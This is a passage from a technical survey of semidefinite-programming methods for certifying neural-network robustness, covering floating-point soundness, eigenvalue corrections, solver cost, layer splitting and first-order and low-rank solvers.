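The semidefinite bound is sound if the arithmetic is exact. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits of each number, and they stop once their solution violates the constraints by less than a small tolerance. The reported bound can therefore be slightly too high. If the true minimum margin is just below zero, the verifier may return "verified" for a false property.

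### Why small violations matter

For a minimisation, an interior-point solver returns two values. The primal value is the margin given by the matrix P it has found, and the dual value is the bound given by its multipliers. The primal value approaches the relaxed minimum from above, so it can be too high even if P satisfies every constraint. The dual value is safer because weak duality puts it at or below the relaxed minimum, provided that a matrix that depends on the multipliers is positive semidefinite. Computed multipliers often leave this matrix with a slightly negative eigenvalue. Ueda and colleagues saw equality constraints fail by about 10⁻⁶ with the solver MOSEK, and they note that one of MOSEK's settings tolerates negative eigenvalues.

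A solution that violates the constraints only slightly can still have a large error in its objective value. *Termination and Verification for Ill-Posed Semidefinite Programming Problems* (Jansson, 2005) gives a program with a 3 × 3 matrix whose optimum is −0.5 for every positive value of a parameter δ. At δ = 0.00001, the solver SDPT3 stopped without a warning at a primal value of −0.770 and a dual value of −0.646. The solver's error measure was about 0.00002, which suggests four correct digits, but neither value had any correct digits.

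A small constraint violation can allow a much larger error when a neuron is always off. If the neuron's output limits are both zero, the program requires P[z²] ≤ 0, and the semidefinite condition P[z]² ≤ P[z²] then forces P[z] to be zero. But if the solver lets P[z²] reach 10⁻⁸, P[z] can reach 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times the violation. This happens because no feasible matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Sremac, Woerdeman and Wolkowicz (2019), in *Error Bounds and Singularity Degree in Semidefinite Programming*, study how severe this failure can be and link severe cases to slow convergence and hidden errors.

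### The eigenvalue correction

A verifier does not need exact multipliers, because it can measure how far they miss and lower the bound accordingly. Let t be the reported bound on the margin f, and let v = (1, h₀, …, h_L) hold the values of a network execution. The correction has five steps:

1. Replace any negative multiplier of an inequality with zero.
2. Build the symmetric matrix M for which vᵀMv equals f(v) plus all the penalty terms, minus t.
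3. Find a number δ ≥ 0 such that no eigenvalue of M is below −δ.
4. Use the known limits on the variables to find a number R that |v|² never exceeds.
5. Return t − δR.

The result is valid because every execution v satisfies vᵀMv ≥ −δ|v|² ≥ −δR. The penalty terms are zero or negative at v, so f(v) − t is at least vᵀMv, and the margin is at least t − δR. The bound holds however the multipliers were obtained.

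For a numerical case, take the two-neuron network with inputs in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, where the relaxation is exact and the largest value of z₁ + z₂ is 2. Let the correct class have a constant score of 1.995. The smallest margin is −0.005, at the input (1, 0), so the property is false. The best multipliers are 1 for the disc and 1 for each product equation. Suppose the solver finds them but reports a bound of 0.005, an error far larger than usual, to keep the numbers readable. A verifier that trusted this bound would return "verified". The matrix M is

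| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **z₁** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **z₂** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With the correct bound, the top left entry would be 1 and the smallest eigenvalue would be 0. With 0.99 instead, it is about −0.0025. On the disc, neither pre-activation exceeds √2, so |v|² is at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6. The corrected bound is 0.005 − 6 × 0.0025, or about −0.010. This is below the true minimum, as it should be, and the verifier returns "unknown". Even multipliers of zero give a valid bound, although it is too loose to be useful. With t = 1.995, the smallest eigenvalue is then −0.707 and the corrected bound is −2.25.

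The factor R grows with the network. If every variable is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, R is the number of rows of M. For the digit classifier with 1,135 rows, δ must stay below about 9 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the loss under 0.01. Dathathri and colleagues include this correction in the function that their solver, SDP-FO, optimises, so every step of the search produces a valid bound. Chiu and Zhang also use a limit on the size of the variables to turn the multipliers from their nonconvex solver into a lower bound.

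The technique comes from general semidefinite programming. In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil subtract the product of δ, the number of rows, and an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of P. Their bound covers every feasible matrix of the relaxation, although a verifier only has to cover true executions. Jansson replaces the number of rows with the number of negative eigenvalues of M, which is 1 in the example. *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) extends the approach to other convex programs.

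### What still needs rigorous arithmetic

The multipliers can be approximate as long as the check is rigorous. Computing the entries of M from the weights and multipliers introduces further rounding errors, which interval arithmetic covers if it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. *VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) is a Matlab toolbox that accounts for all rounding errors in this way.

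A trustworthy certificate requires a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of M. Large problems often use the Lanczos method, which needs only products of M with vectors, but its estimates approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so the resulting correction is too small. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound with a full eigenvalue decomposition, which takes five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. The decomposition still runs in ordinary floating point, so a small rounding error remains. A rigorous alternative is to add δ to the diagonal of M and attempt a Cholesky factorisation. If the factorisation succeeds with a margin larger than its worst possible rounding error, no eigenvalue of M is below −δ.

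The pre-activation bounds must also be rigorous, because both the constraints and R depend on them. Bound propagation that rounds to the nearest floating-point number can return an upper bound slightly below a value that the neuron reaches. The optimization problem then excludes a real execution of the network. An eigenvalue correction cannot fix this, and it cannot fix a constraint that is false even in exact arithmetic, such as the pairwise constraint in LipSDP-Network.

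Computing a rigorous bound adds little to the running time. Jansson and colleagues computed rigorous lower bounds for all 85 problems they tried from a standard library, and the median time was 4.5% of the time SDPT3 needed for the approximate solution. One of the largest problems they solved had a matrix with 1,001 rows, close to the size of the digit classifier's. SDPT3 ran out of memory on it, so they used SDPA instead, which took 3,688 seconds. The rigorous lower bound took another 45 seconds. SDPT3's own warnings were a poor substitute for such bounds. Freund, Ordóñez and Toh had earlier found that 32 of the 85 problems were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data could make them infeasible, and SDPT3 gave no warning on 27 of those.

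### Interior-point vanishing in deep networks

A semidefinite program is strictly feasible if some matrix with only positive eigenvalues satisfies all the constraints, with any inequalities holding strictly. A single execution of the network gives a matrix of rank one, which does not qualify, but the average of the matrices from enough different executions can. Interior-point methods rely on strict feasibility because they move through matrices with positive eigenvalues and stop when the primal and dual values meet, which may never happen without strict feasibility.

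Ueda and colleagues call the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks interior-point vanishing. To test for it, they maximised the smallest eigenvalue over all feasible matrices. A positive maximum means the program is strictly feasible. They used networks with 20 neurons per layer, handwritten digits reduced to 5 × 5 pixels and a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. The average maximum fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten layers the solver finished only 9 of the 50 problems, and the values it found were slightly negative. With 16 layers it finished none. Pictures of clothing gave similar results.

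They offer two explanations, and neither is convincing. One is that a neuron that is always off forces a zero onto the diagonal of P, which rules out strict feasibility. That is true if the neuron's computed upper bound is zero, but they remove all such neurons beforehand. They argue that bound propagation misses some neurons that are always off, but a missed neuron has a positive upper bound, so this constraint no longer forces its diagonal entry to zero.

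The other explanation is a theorem that the smallest eigenvalue is at most the squared length of a neuron's weights and bias, times a factor of at least 1. For this limit to be as low as 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, some neuron's weights and bias would need a combined length below 0.00006. Trained neurons rarely have weights and biases that small, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the measured values.

The limits on hidden neurons may be a more direct cause. If a neuron's output lies between α and β, its vector in the relaxation is at most (β − α)/2 away from the axis, so the smallest eigenvalue of P is at most (β − α)²/4. If the output can vary by only 0.001, that eigenvalue is at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Tighter limits improve the bound but shrink the interior of the feasible set.

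Ueda and colleagues removed the constraints one group at a time to find which were responsible. The product equations and the upper limits on hidden neurons had the strongest effect. Removing the upper limits raised the smallest eigenvalue at eight layers to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but the eigenvalue still fell with depth whichever group they removed.

They then tried five remedies on full-size digit images, using a standard-precision solver and ten images for each of 35 networks. B-Remove drops the limits on hidden neurons. ε-SDP lets each product equation differ from zero by up to 0.01. W-Scale rescales the weights so that no neuron has very small ones. The table shows how often the solver brought the primal and dual values within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

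| Layers | Plain program | LayerSDP | B-Remove | ε-SDP | W-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% | 24% | 0% |

The other two remedies, another rescaling and a relaxation based on the leaky ReLU, did no better than W-Scale. The existing programs failed on 41% of the problems, and B-Remove solved 88% of those. LayerSDP did worse than the plain program, so its extra cuts seem to increase the numerical difficulty.

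A solver can solve a program without certifying the image, and Ueda and colleagues do not report how many images B-Remove certifies. They found that it loosened the bound only slightly, but they measured this only where every method had converged, which excludes almost all the networks with ten or more layers. Raghunathan and colleagues, by contrast, had found the limits on hidden neurons essential for certification. The evidence from networks used in earlier research is also limited to one problem for each of four networks, solved in standard precision. Two of the three two-layer networks had positive values, at least as large as those of the small two-layer networks whose problems were solved without trouble.

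Losing strict feasibility makes the solver less reliable, but the eigenvalue correction remains valid. Jansson proves the corrected bound without assuming strict feasibility, as long as the variables have known limits, which they always do in a network. A verifier could drop the limits from the program, as B-Remove does, and still use them to compute R. It risks a loose bound, because poor multipliers lead to a large correction.

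### Comparison with exact and proof-producing solvers

SMT solvers for ReLU networks split a query into cases in which every remaining constraint is linear. If a case contains no counterexample, its inequalities can be multiplied by non-negative weights and added to give a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. If the weights are fractions, a small independent program can check this with exact addition and multiplication. A proof-producing solver records the weights for every case, so the user only has to trust the checker.

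A semidefinite certificate can meet the same standard. After the correction, a checker can treat the multipliers as exact fractions and factorise the matrix exactly to confirm that it is positive semidefinite. One matrix then replaces a search tree that may have exponentially many cases. The identity that proved z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.5 is a proof of this kind.

Linear and semidefinite programs differ when the bound has no slack. A linear program with rational data has a rational optimum, so an exact solver can settle a query even if its minimum margin is exactly zero. A semidefinite program can have an irrational optimum. For the two-neuron network whose inputs form a square, the optimum is 1 + √2, so a certificate with rational entries can only prove a slightly weaker bound.

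Exact arithmetic is slow. Jansson and colleagues gave several linear programming solvers an hour on dense test problems. Those using exact fractions solved problems with up to 200 variables and constraints, while an approximate solver followed by a rigorous correction reached 1,500. Many neural network verifiers avoid this delay by computing in floating point as if it were exact. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists the SMT-based Marabou among the tools that ignore rounding both in their own calculations and in the network's.

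### Real-number proofs and deployed networks

A correct proof about a network in real arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs. Deployed networks round after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In single precision, evaluating from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build networks whose classifications change with the precision or the order of operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the classifications do not change this way in real arithmetic.

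Murray attacked a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes with exact fractions. It certifies an image when the margin exceeds the allowed radius times a Lipschitz constant. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 10⁻⁶ or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the next layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found an image within the radius that the deployed network classifies differently. On a similarly altered network for small photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

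The danger is therefore small for ordinary networks, but someone who controls the weights can exploit rounding errors. Murray calculates how much rounding can change the network's scores for any input within the radius, and requires the margin to exceed this amount as well. In single precision, this requirement reduced the share of images both certified and correctly classified from 95.40% to 95.31% on digits, and from 35.95% to 27.52% on small photographs. A semidefinite verifier could subtract the same kind of allowance from its margin after the eigenvalue correction. The allowance assumes standard rounding, so it does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

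The most direct approach is to verify the deployed code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general-purpose program verifiers performed on 912 such problems. With no added model of the mathematical library functions, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also reported 121 violations that do not exist. ESBMC made no errors in that setting but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

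## What the semidefinite program costs to solve, and how the cost has been cut

The semidefinite programs behind these certificates took from minutes to hours per image to solve. The amount of computation depends on n, the number of rows in the matrix P, and m, the number of constraints. *SDP-CROWN*, which uses the semidefinite program to derive linear bounds that are faster to compute, puts the growth at n³ (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), while Dathathri and colleagues put it at n⁶. Both can be right, because the exponent depends on how m grows with n.

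### One step of an interior-point method

Slack variables turn the inequalities into equations, and the program takes the form

minimise ⟨C, P⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, P⟩ = bₖ for k = 1, …, m, with P positive semidefinite,

where ⟨A, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Give each constraint a multiplier yₖ and let S = C − y₁A₁ − … − y_mA_m. If S is positive semidefinite, b·y is a lower bound on the optimum. An interior-point method maximises b·y + μ log det S while it shrinks the weight μ towards zero. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as an eigenvalue of S approaches zero, which keeps S positive definite. Each iteration is a Newton step in y, and it needs the m × m matrix H with entries

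Hₖₗ = ⟨Aₖ, S⁻¹AₗS⁻¹⟩.

The work in one step, leaving out constant factors, is as follows:

1. Adding up S takes mn² operations, and so does computing the gradient, as *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) points out.
2. Inverting S takes n³.
3. Computing S⁻¹AₗS⁻¹ takes n³ for each constraint, or n³m in total.
4. Each of the m² entries of H then takes n², or n²m² in total.
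5. Solving the linear system with matrix H takes m³.

Each step therefore takes time of order n³m + n²m² + m³. Storing S and H takes memory of order n² + m². Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021) give the same formula in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*. Solvers such as MOSEK update P and y together, which changes only the constants. According to Zhang (2023), in *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth*, the number of steps hardly grows with the size of the program in practice.

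### When the sixth power applies

If the number of constraints m is proportional to n², both n²m² and m³ grow as n⁶, and memory grows as n⁴. Dathathri and colleagues give these figures, with n as the number of neurons. But the plain program has far fewer than n² constraints, because each hidden neuron contributes only two linear inequalities, one product equation and one limit on its square, and each input contributes one limit.

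A digit classifier with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 200 neurons gives a matrix with 1 + 784 + 1,000 = 1,785 rows and a program with 4,785 constraints, including P[1] = 1. One step takes about 10¹⁴ operations, whereas n⁶ would be 3 × 10¹⁹. The matrix H takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, whereas n⁴ numbers would need 80 terabytes.

Even 10¹⁴ operations is an overestimate. Every constraint of the quadratic program is a product of two linear expressions, so two vectors describe its matrix Aₖ. Multiplying S⁻¹ by two vectors takes n² operations instead of n³, and each entry of H then needs only a few dot products of length n. Computing H takes n²m + nm² operations, and the whole step takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹. When m is proportional to n, every term is cubic in n. How much of this saving a general solver achieves depends on its implementation.

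The sixth power does apply to some versions of the program. The doubly non-negative relaxation has a sign condition for every entry of the matrix, and the number of constraints also grows quadratically with a full set of product cuts or of slope constraints between pairs of neurons. The sixth power also applies if the solver receives the program with every entry of P as a separate unknown, because the Newton system then has a row for each entry. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point method would need about 10 petabytes for a network with n = 10,000 activations, which is the memory needed to store half of a symmetric matrix with n²/2 rows. With four constraints per activation, the same calculation gives about 6 gigabytes.

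Running time and memory still limit the size of problem that general solvers can handle. Zheng and colleagues put the limit on an ordinary computer at a few hundred rows and a few thousand constraints, while Zhang puts it at a few thousand rows. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) reports that, for a problem with dense H, the solver SeDuMi ran out of memory beyond about 800 rows on a 16-gigabyte workstation.

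### Splitting the matrix by layer

The plain program's constraints use only some entries of P. A product equation involves a neuron and the layer before it, so no constraint contains the product of an input and a third-layer neuron. The unused entries matter only because P must be positive semidefinite. LayerSDP, by Batten and colleagues, leaves them out. It has one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, with rows for 1, hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁. Each matrix must be positive semidefinite, and neighbouring matrices must have equal values in the entries they share.

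The bound stays the same because of a theorem about matrices with blanks, which Zheng and colleagues trace to 1984. An example from their review is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | ? |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ? | 1 | 2 |

The upper left and lower right 2 × 2 blocks are positive semidefinite. Writing 2 in the blanks makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite, while writing 0 does not. The theorem uses a graph with a point for each row and an edge between two points if their entry is known. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a shortcut, an edge between two points that are not neighbours on the cycle. If the graph is chordal, the blanks can be filled to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite exactly when every fully known block is positive semidefinite.

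The proof treats the entries of each matrix as dot products between vectors. Of two neighbouring matrices, one describes vectors for 1, h₀ and h₁, and the other describes vectors for 1, h₁ and h₂. The vectors for 1 and h₁ may differ between the two, but their dot products agree, so a rotation, with a reflection if necessary, moves one pair exactly onto the other. All the vectors then lie in one space, and their dot products fill in the missing entries of the full matrix. Repeating this step adds the remaining layers one at a time.

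The theorem fails without shortcuts. For example, four unit vectors around a cycle cannot have dot products 1, 1, 1 and −1 between neighbours, even though each pair is possible by itself. Two unit vectors with dot product 1 are equal, so the first three products make all four vectors equal, and the fourth product must then be 1.

For the classifier with five hidden layers of 200, splitting has these effects:

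| | One matrix | Split by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix orders | 1,785 | 985 and four of 401 |
| Distinct entries | 1,594,005 | 808,009 |
| Sum of the cubed orders | 5.7 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ |
| Constraints | 4,785 | 85,989 |

The last row shows the drawback of splitting. Two neighbouring matrices share a block with 201 rows, so making them agree takes 20,300 equations. With m this much larger than n, solving the system with H takes most of the time, as *RepLAB* (2019) notes. If H were dense, it would now take up 59 gigabytes. Many of its entries are zero because an equation affects only two of the matrices, but each set of 20,300 equations still forms a dense block. Factorising four such blocks takes more than 3 × 10¹³ operations, so splitting alone may save little on layers this wide.

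Splitting a matrix into smaller ones can make the program harder to solve. No constraint multiplies two inputs together, so the theorem would allow the one matrix of order 985 to be replaced by 784 matrices of order 202, each with rows for 1, one input and the first hidden layer. Linking these matrices would take almost 16 million more equations. *Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Guaranteed Near-Linear Time Complexity via Dualized Clique Tree* (2017) proves that a split program takes time of order ω⁶n per step, where ω is the largest block order. This guarantee is useful only for small ω. Zhang proves a similar guarantee for programs that keep the overlapping blocks in one sparse matrix, provided that each constraint also involves only a small group of variables. A product equation fails this condition because it involves the whole previous layer. On problems with many small blocks, such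 as power grids, Zhang found that MOSEK took 2 to 100 times longer with separate, linked matrices than with one sparse matrix. It is unclear whether the same slowdown occurs for networks, which have a few large blocks.

DeepSDP, whose variables are the multipliers, can use the same structure. Its large matrix has known zeros instead of unspecified entries, and a companion theorem allows the matrix to be written as a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) applies this decomposition and proves the result equivalent to the original.

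### What the splitting saved

Batten and colleagues timed LayerSDP against the plain program on digit classifiers. They also tried a variant, FastSDP, whose neighbouring matrices must agree only on the values of the shared neurons, not their products. FastSDP needs 200 equations per pair of matrices instead of 20,300. The table gives seconds per image and the share of images certified. The times for the plain program are averages over three images.

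| Hidden layers | Plain program | LayerSDP | FastSDP | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 2,456 s | 545 s, 75% | 31 s, 24% | 21% |
| 8 of 100 | 2,386 s | 470 s, 35% | 39 s, 18% | 18% |
| 5 of 200 | 16,030 s | 2,133 s, 92% | 89 s, 33% | 30% |
| 8 of 200 | 19,698 s | 1,874 s, 42% | 131 s, 27% | 27% |

LayerSDP was between 4 and 11 times faster than the plain program. FastSDP was faster still, so the linking equations account for most of LayerSDP's running time. They also account for most of LayerSDP's advantage over the linear program, because FastSDP certified at most three percentage points more than the linear program. In FastSDP, the two copies of a layer's vectors have the same heights but can have different lengths and angles, in which case no rotation makes them match.

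LayerSDP also removes every neuron that is always off, which may have saved as much time as the splitting. Two of the networks from the 2018 experiment have a single hidden layer, so they can't be split by layer. LayerSDP still cut the time from 2,453 to 12 seconds on the network trained for the linear relaxation, and from 17,726 to 3,392 seconds on the one trained for the gradient bound. Some of this reduction may come from how the two implementations pass the program to MOSEK. In deeper networks, removing neurons also makes splitting more effective. If half the neurons in a layer are off, the number of linking equations falls to about a quarter.

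### SDP-FO: eigenvectors in place of factorisations

All these programs still rely on an interior-point method to find an accurate solution, but verification doesn't need one because any multipliers give a valid bound. SDP-FO, the solver by Dathathri and colleagues, improves the multipliers by small gradient steps, without using P or the Newton system.

It first rescales every variable to lie between −1 and 1. It then looks for an upper bound on the rival's score minus the correct one, so a negative bound is a proof. With multipliers λ, the objective plus its penalty terms is a quadratic function c + g·x + ½xᵀHx, where H now stands for this function's matrix of second derivatives. Put g and H into a matrix M with block rows (0, gᵀ) and (g, H), and let v = (1, x). The function then equals c + ½vᵀMv. Choose a non-negative number κᵢ for each entry of v. If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ)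 − M is negative, let δ be its size; otherwise let δ = 0. The eigenvalue correction then gives the bound

c + ½ Σ(κᵢ + δ).

The solver minimises this bound, and the only remaining constraints are that the entries of λ and κ be nonnegative. With λ = 0, the best κ gives the same bound as interval arithmetic. For the network with two hidden neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 2, the search therefore starts at a bound of 4, and its limit is the semidefinite bound of 2.414.

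Each step has three parts:

1. Find the eigenvector w that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M, using the Lanczos method.
2. Hold w fixed and compute the gradient of the bound with respect to λ and κ.
3. Move λ and κ against the gradient, then replace any negative entries with zero.

The Lanczos method only multiplies the matrix M by vectors, so the solver never has to store it. The penalised objective consists of the network's layers and some entry-by-entry products, so automatic differentiation can compute M times a vector in about the time of a few passes through the network. Memory use is proportional to the number of activations, and the calculation can run entirely on a GPU.

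This let Dathathri and colleagues apply the relaxation to convolutional networks, which were out of reach for their interior-point solver. In 2020 they reported these results on 500 test images of digits or small photographs:

| Network and images | Activations | Survived the attack | Certified by SDP-FO | Certified by the LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A, digits | about 10,000 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
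| CNN-A, photographs | about 10,000 | 53.0% | 39.6% | 5.8% |
| CNN-B, photographs | about 20,000 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for photographs. None of the three networks had been trained to be easy to verify. A convolutional problem took up to three hours on one GPU. On the larger network (last row), the method could not verify about half of the images on which the attack failed. Dathathri and colleagues saw this gap widen further in early tests on still larger networks.

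They also verified a property with a quadratic objective for a decoder, the half of an autoencoder that turns a short code into an image. The property was that the squared distance between the decoder's output and the original image stays below a limit when the code changes. SDP-FO verified this for changes about 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could.

Gradient steps are sensitive to their settings. When Batten and colleagues ran SDP-FO on the four networks with five or eight hidden layers, it certified no images within its iteration limit. Ueda and colleagues argue that the loss of strictly feasible points in deep networks hurts first-order methods like this one even more than interior-point methods, which may partly explain the failure.

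### Low-rank factorisation

Chiu and Zhang keep P but store it in compressed form as P = UUᵀ, where U has n rows and only r columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the program no longer needs that constraint. Each row of U is one variable's vector, now with r coordinates. The two-neuron example needs only r = 2, because all the vectors of its relaxed optimum lie in a plane. For the classifier whose P has 1,785 rows, choosing r = 10 gives U 17,850 entries, compared with 1.6 million distinct entries in P.

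However, the constraints are quadratic in U, so the problem is no longer convex and a solver may stop at a local optimum. For example, the maximum of ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1 is 1, at x = 1. With r = 1, the solver can get stuck at x = −1, where the value is ½, because moving towards 0 lowers the value. With r = 2, the vector X can rotate from −E to E while keeping its length of 1. During the rotation, the relaxation allows a value of ¾ + ¼x, where x is the component of X along E. This value rises steadily from ½ to 1, so the extra coordinate has turned the local optimum at x = −1 into a saddle point.

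A local optimum also gives no lower bound, so Chiu and Zhang compute one from the multipliers that the nonlinear solver returns along with U. The dual problem is the same for every r, so the eigenvalue correction turns these multipliers into a valid bound. If the corrected bound is well below the margin at U, the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue gives a direction for leaving the saddle point. The method adds a column to U in that direction and solves again. In practice, at most ten columns were enough to reduce the gap to about 10⁻⁸, although a guarantee can require on the order of √n columns.

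The proof that the multipliers certify a global optimum assumes that every neuron has a nonzero pre-activation and a vector that does not lie on the axis. Chiu and Zhang call this condition mild, but a true execution of the network violates it, because all its vectors lie on the axis. An active neuron's constraints z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0 then have parallel gradients, so the solver can divide the multiplier between them in many ways. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where the relaxation is exact and its only solution is an execution. The bound is still valid in that case, but the solver may return multipliers that make it looser than necessary.

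Their main experiment used three networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and limited the 2-norm of the allowed changes. The table shows how many of 1,000 digit images were certified and the average time per image on a laptop.

| Training | Radius | Survived the attack | Low-rank, with pre-activation bounds | Low-rank, without | Best linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against attacks | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 757 (28 s) | 209 (8 s) |
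| against attacks | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 392 (20 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| for a linear relaxation | 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 350 (23 s) | 23 (20 s) |
| ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 187 (30 s) | 37 (19 s) |

On the adversarially trained network, only 12 of the 774 surviving images were undecided at radius 1.0. Pre-activation bounds made little difference on that network, but they doubled the number of certificates on the ordinary one. In most of the reported results, the low-rank method took less than ten times as long as the linear program.

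Zhang, Papalia and colleagues found that the same approach is harder to apply to the tighter doubly non-negative relaxation. Many of the sign conditions hold with equality at the solution, so the multipliers are not unique, and the ones the solver returns may fail to certify an optimal solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the admissible multipliers for a set that works. This search is itself a semidefinite program as large as the one they wanted to avoid, and they leave a search that needs less computation to future work. With r = 2, their method found the relaxation's global optimum in 84 to 100% of queries, depending on the architecture, but all of these were on random networks with two inputs. In a separate timing test, the direct interior-point solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. The matrix for that network has at least 287 rows and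 so more than 41,000 sign conditions, which is the case where the sixth power applies.

A convex method can also take advantage of low rank. Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, solve the Newton system iteratively instead of factorising it, which in theory reduces each step to n³ time and n² memory. Because the method is convex, it cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. It is a general solver and was not designed for neural networks.

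### One program for all rival classes

Every method so far solves a separate program for each rival class, which means nine per digit image but 99 per image when there are 100 classes. Boyer and colleagues combine them. They give each rival class k a selector βₖ that is 0 or 1, require the selectors to add up to 1, and minimise

f(x)[y] − Σ βₖ f(x)[k].

At the minimum, the selector βₖ is 1 for the rival with the smallest margin, so the minimum equals the smallest of the separate minimum margins. The constraint βₖ² = βₖ restricts each selector to 0 or 1 and is itself quadratic, so the program remains quadratic. In the semidefinite relaxation, the selectors become extra rows of the matrix for the last two hidden layers. A rival needs no selector if its highest possible score is below another rival's lowest.

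Combining the classes does not by itself tighten the relaxation. With the same constraints, a feasible matrix for one rival's program becomes feasible for the combined program when that rival's selector is set to 1, so the combined bound cannot exceed the smallest separate bound. Boyer and colleagues compensate by adding cuts. One requires the selected rival to score at least as high as the others. The combined program also includes 60 to 100% of the product cuts that Lan and colleagues introduced, while the separate programs could handle only 10%.

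Boyer and colleagues also shrink the matrices by removing neurons that are always on or always off. A neuron that is always on is a linear function of the layer before it, so they substitute that function for the neuron. This would not loosen the bound in a program with one large matrix, but the split program has no entries for the products that substitution creates between non-neighbouring layers. They replace these products with linear limits, which loosens the bound. They keep all the always-on neurons in the last hidden layer because that layer appears in the objective. In their tests, this pruning cut the time for Lan and colleagues' program by more than half. It cut the time for the combined program by more than 60% when always-on neurons outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to 1.

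The main comparison used retrained versions of two digit classifiers from earlier tests, 9×100 and 9×200, and a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows how many correctly classified images each method certified and the average time per image.

| Network | Rival classes | Combined program | Lan and colleagues | LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×100 | 9 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) |
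| 9×200 | 9 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | one image only (92,776 s) | one image only (72,136 s) |

With 100 classes, the combined program took 35 minutes per image, while Lan and colleagues' method took almost 26 hours on the only image tested. The 121 certificates are for easy queries on a weak classifier, because the radius was only 0.001 and the network classified 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

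With ten classes, the combined program has no clear advantage. On the 9×100 network it was the slowest of the three and certified 16 fewer images than the others. On the 9×200 network it certified 15 more, probably because of its additional cuts, but took more than five times as long as LayerSDP. LayerSDP's time grows linearly with the number of classes, because each class adds one program of the same size, although Boyer and colleagues write that it grows exponentially. On the CIFAR-100 network, LayerSDP needed about 730 seconds per rival class, and the combined program took about as long as three LayerSDP programs. On the 9×100 network, it took as long as 95 LayerSDP programs.

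Boyer and colleagues suggest using the combined program inside branch and bound, but they have not yet built such a verifier. Each split on a neuron's phase makes that neuron stable and can stabilise others, so the pruned program would shrink as the search goes deeper.

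## Cheaper bounds that keep part of the semidefinite program

Even after pruning neurons and combining rival classes, a verifier must solve at least one program with large matrices for each image. Zhang and colleagues note that the semidefinite condition enforces relations between neurons that would otherwise require infinitely many linear constraints. A verifier may need only a few of these relations. In the two-neuron example, the semidefinite program lowered the linear bound from 3 to 2.414 by limiting the combined length of the two pre-activation vectors. A verifier can keep a limit of this kind without the matrix, or it can reserve the full program for the queries that need it.

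### Why bound propagation turns a ball into a box

Bound propagation works backwards from the margin:

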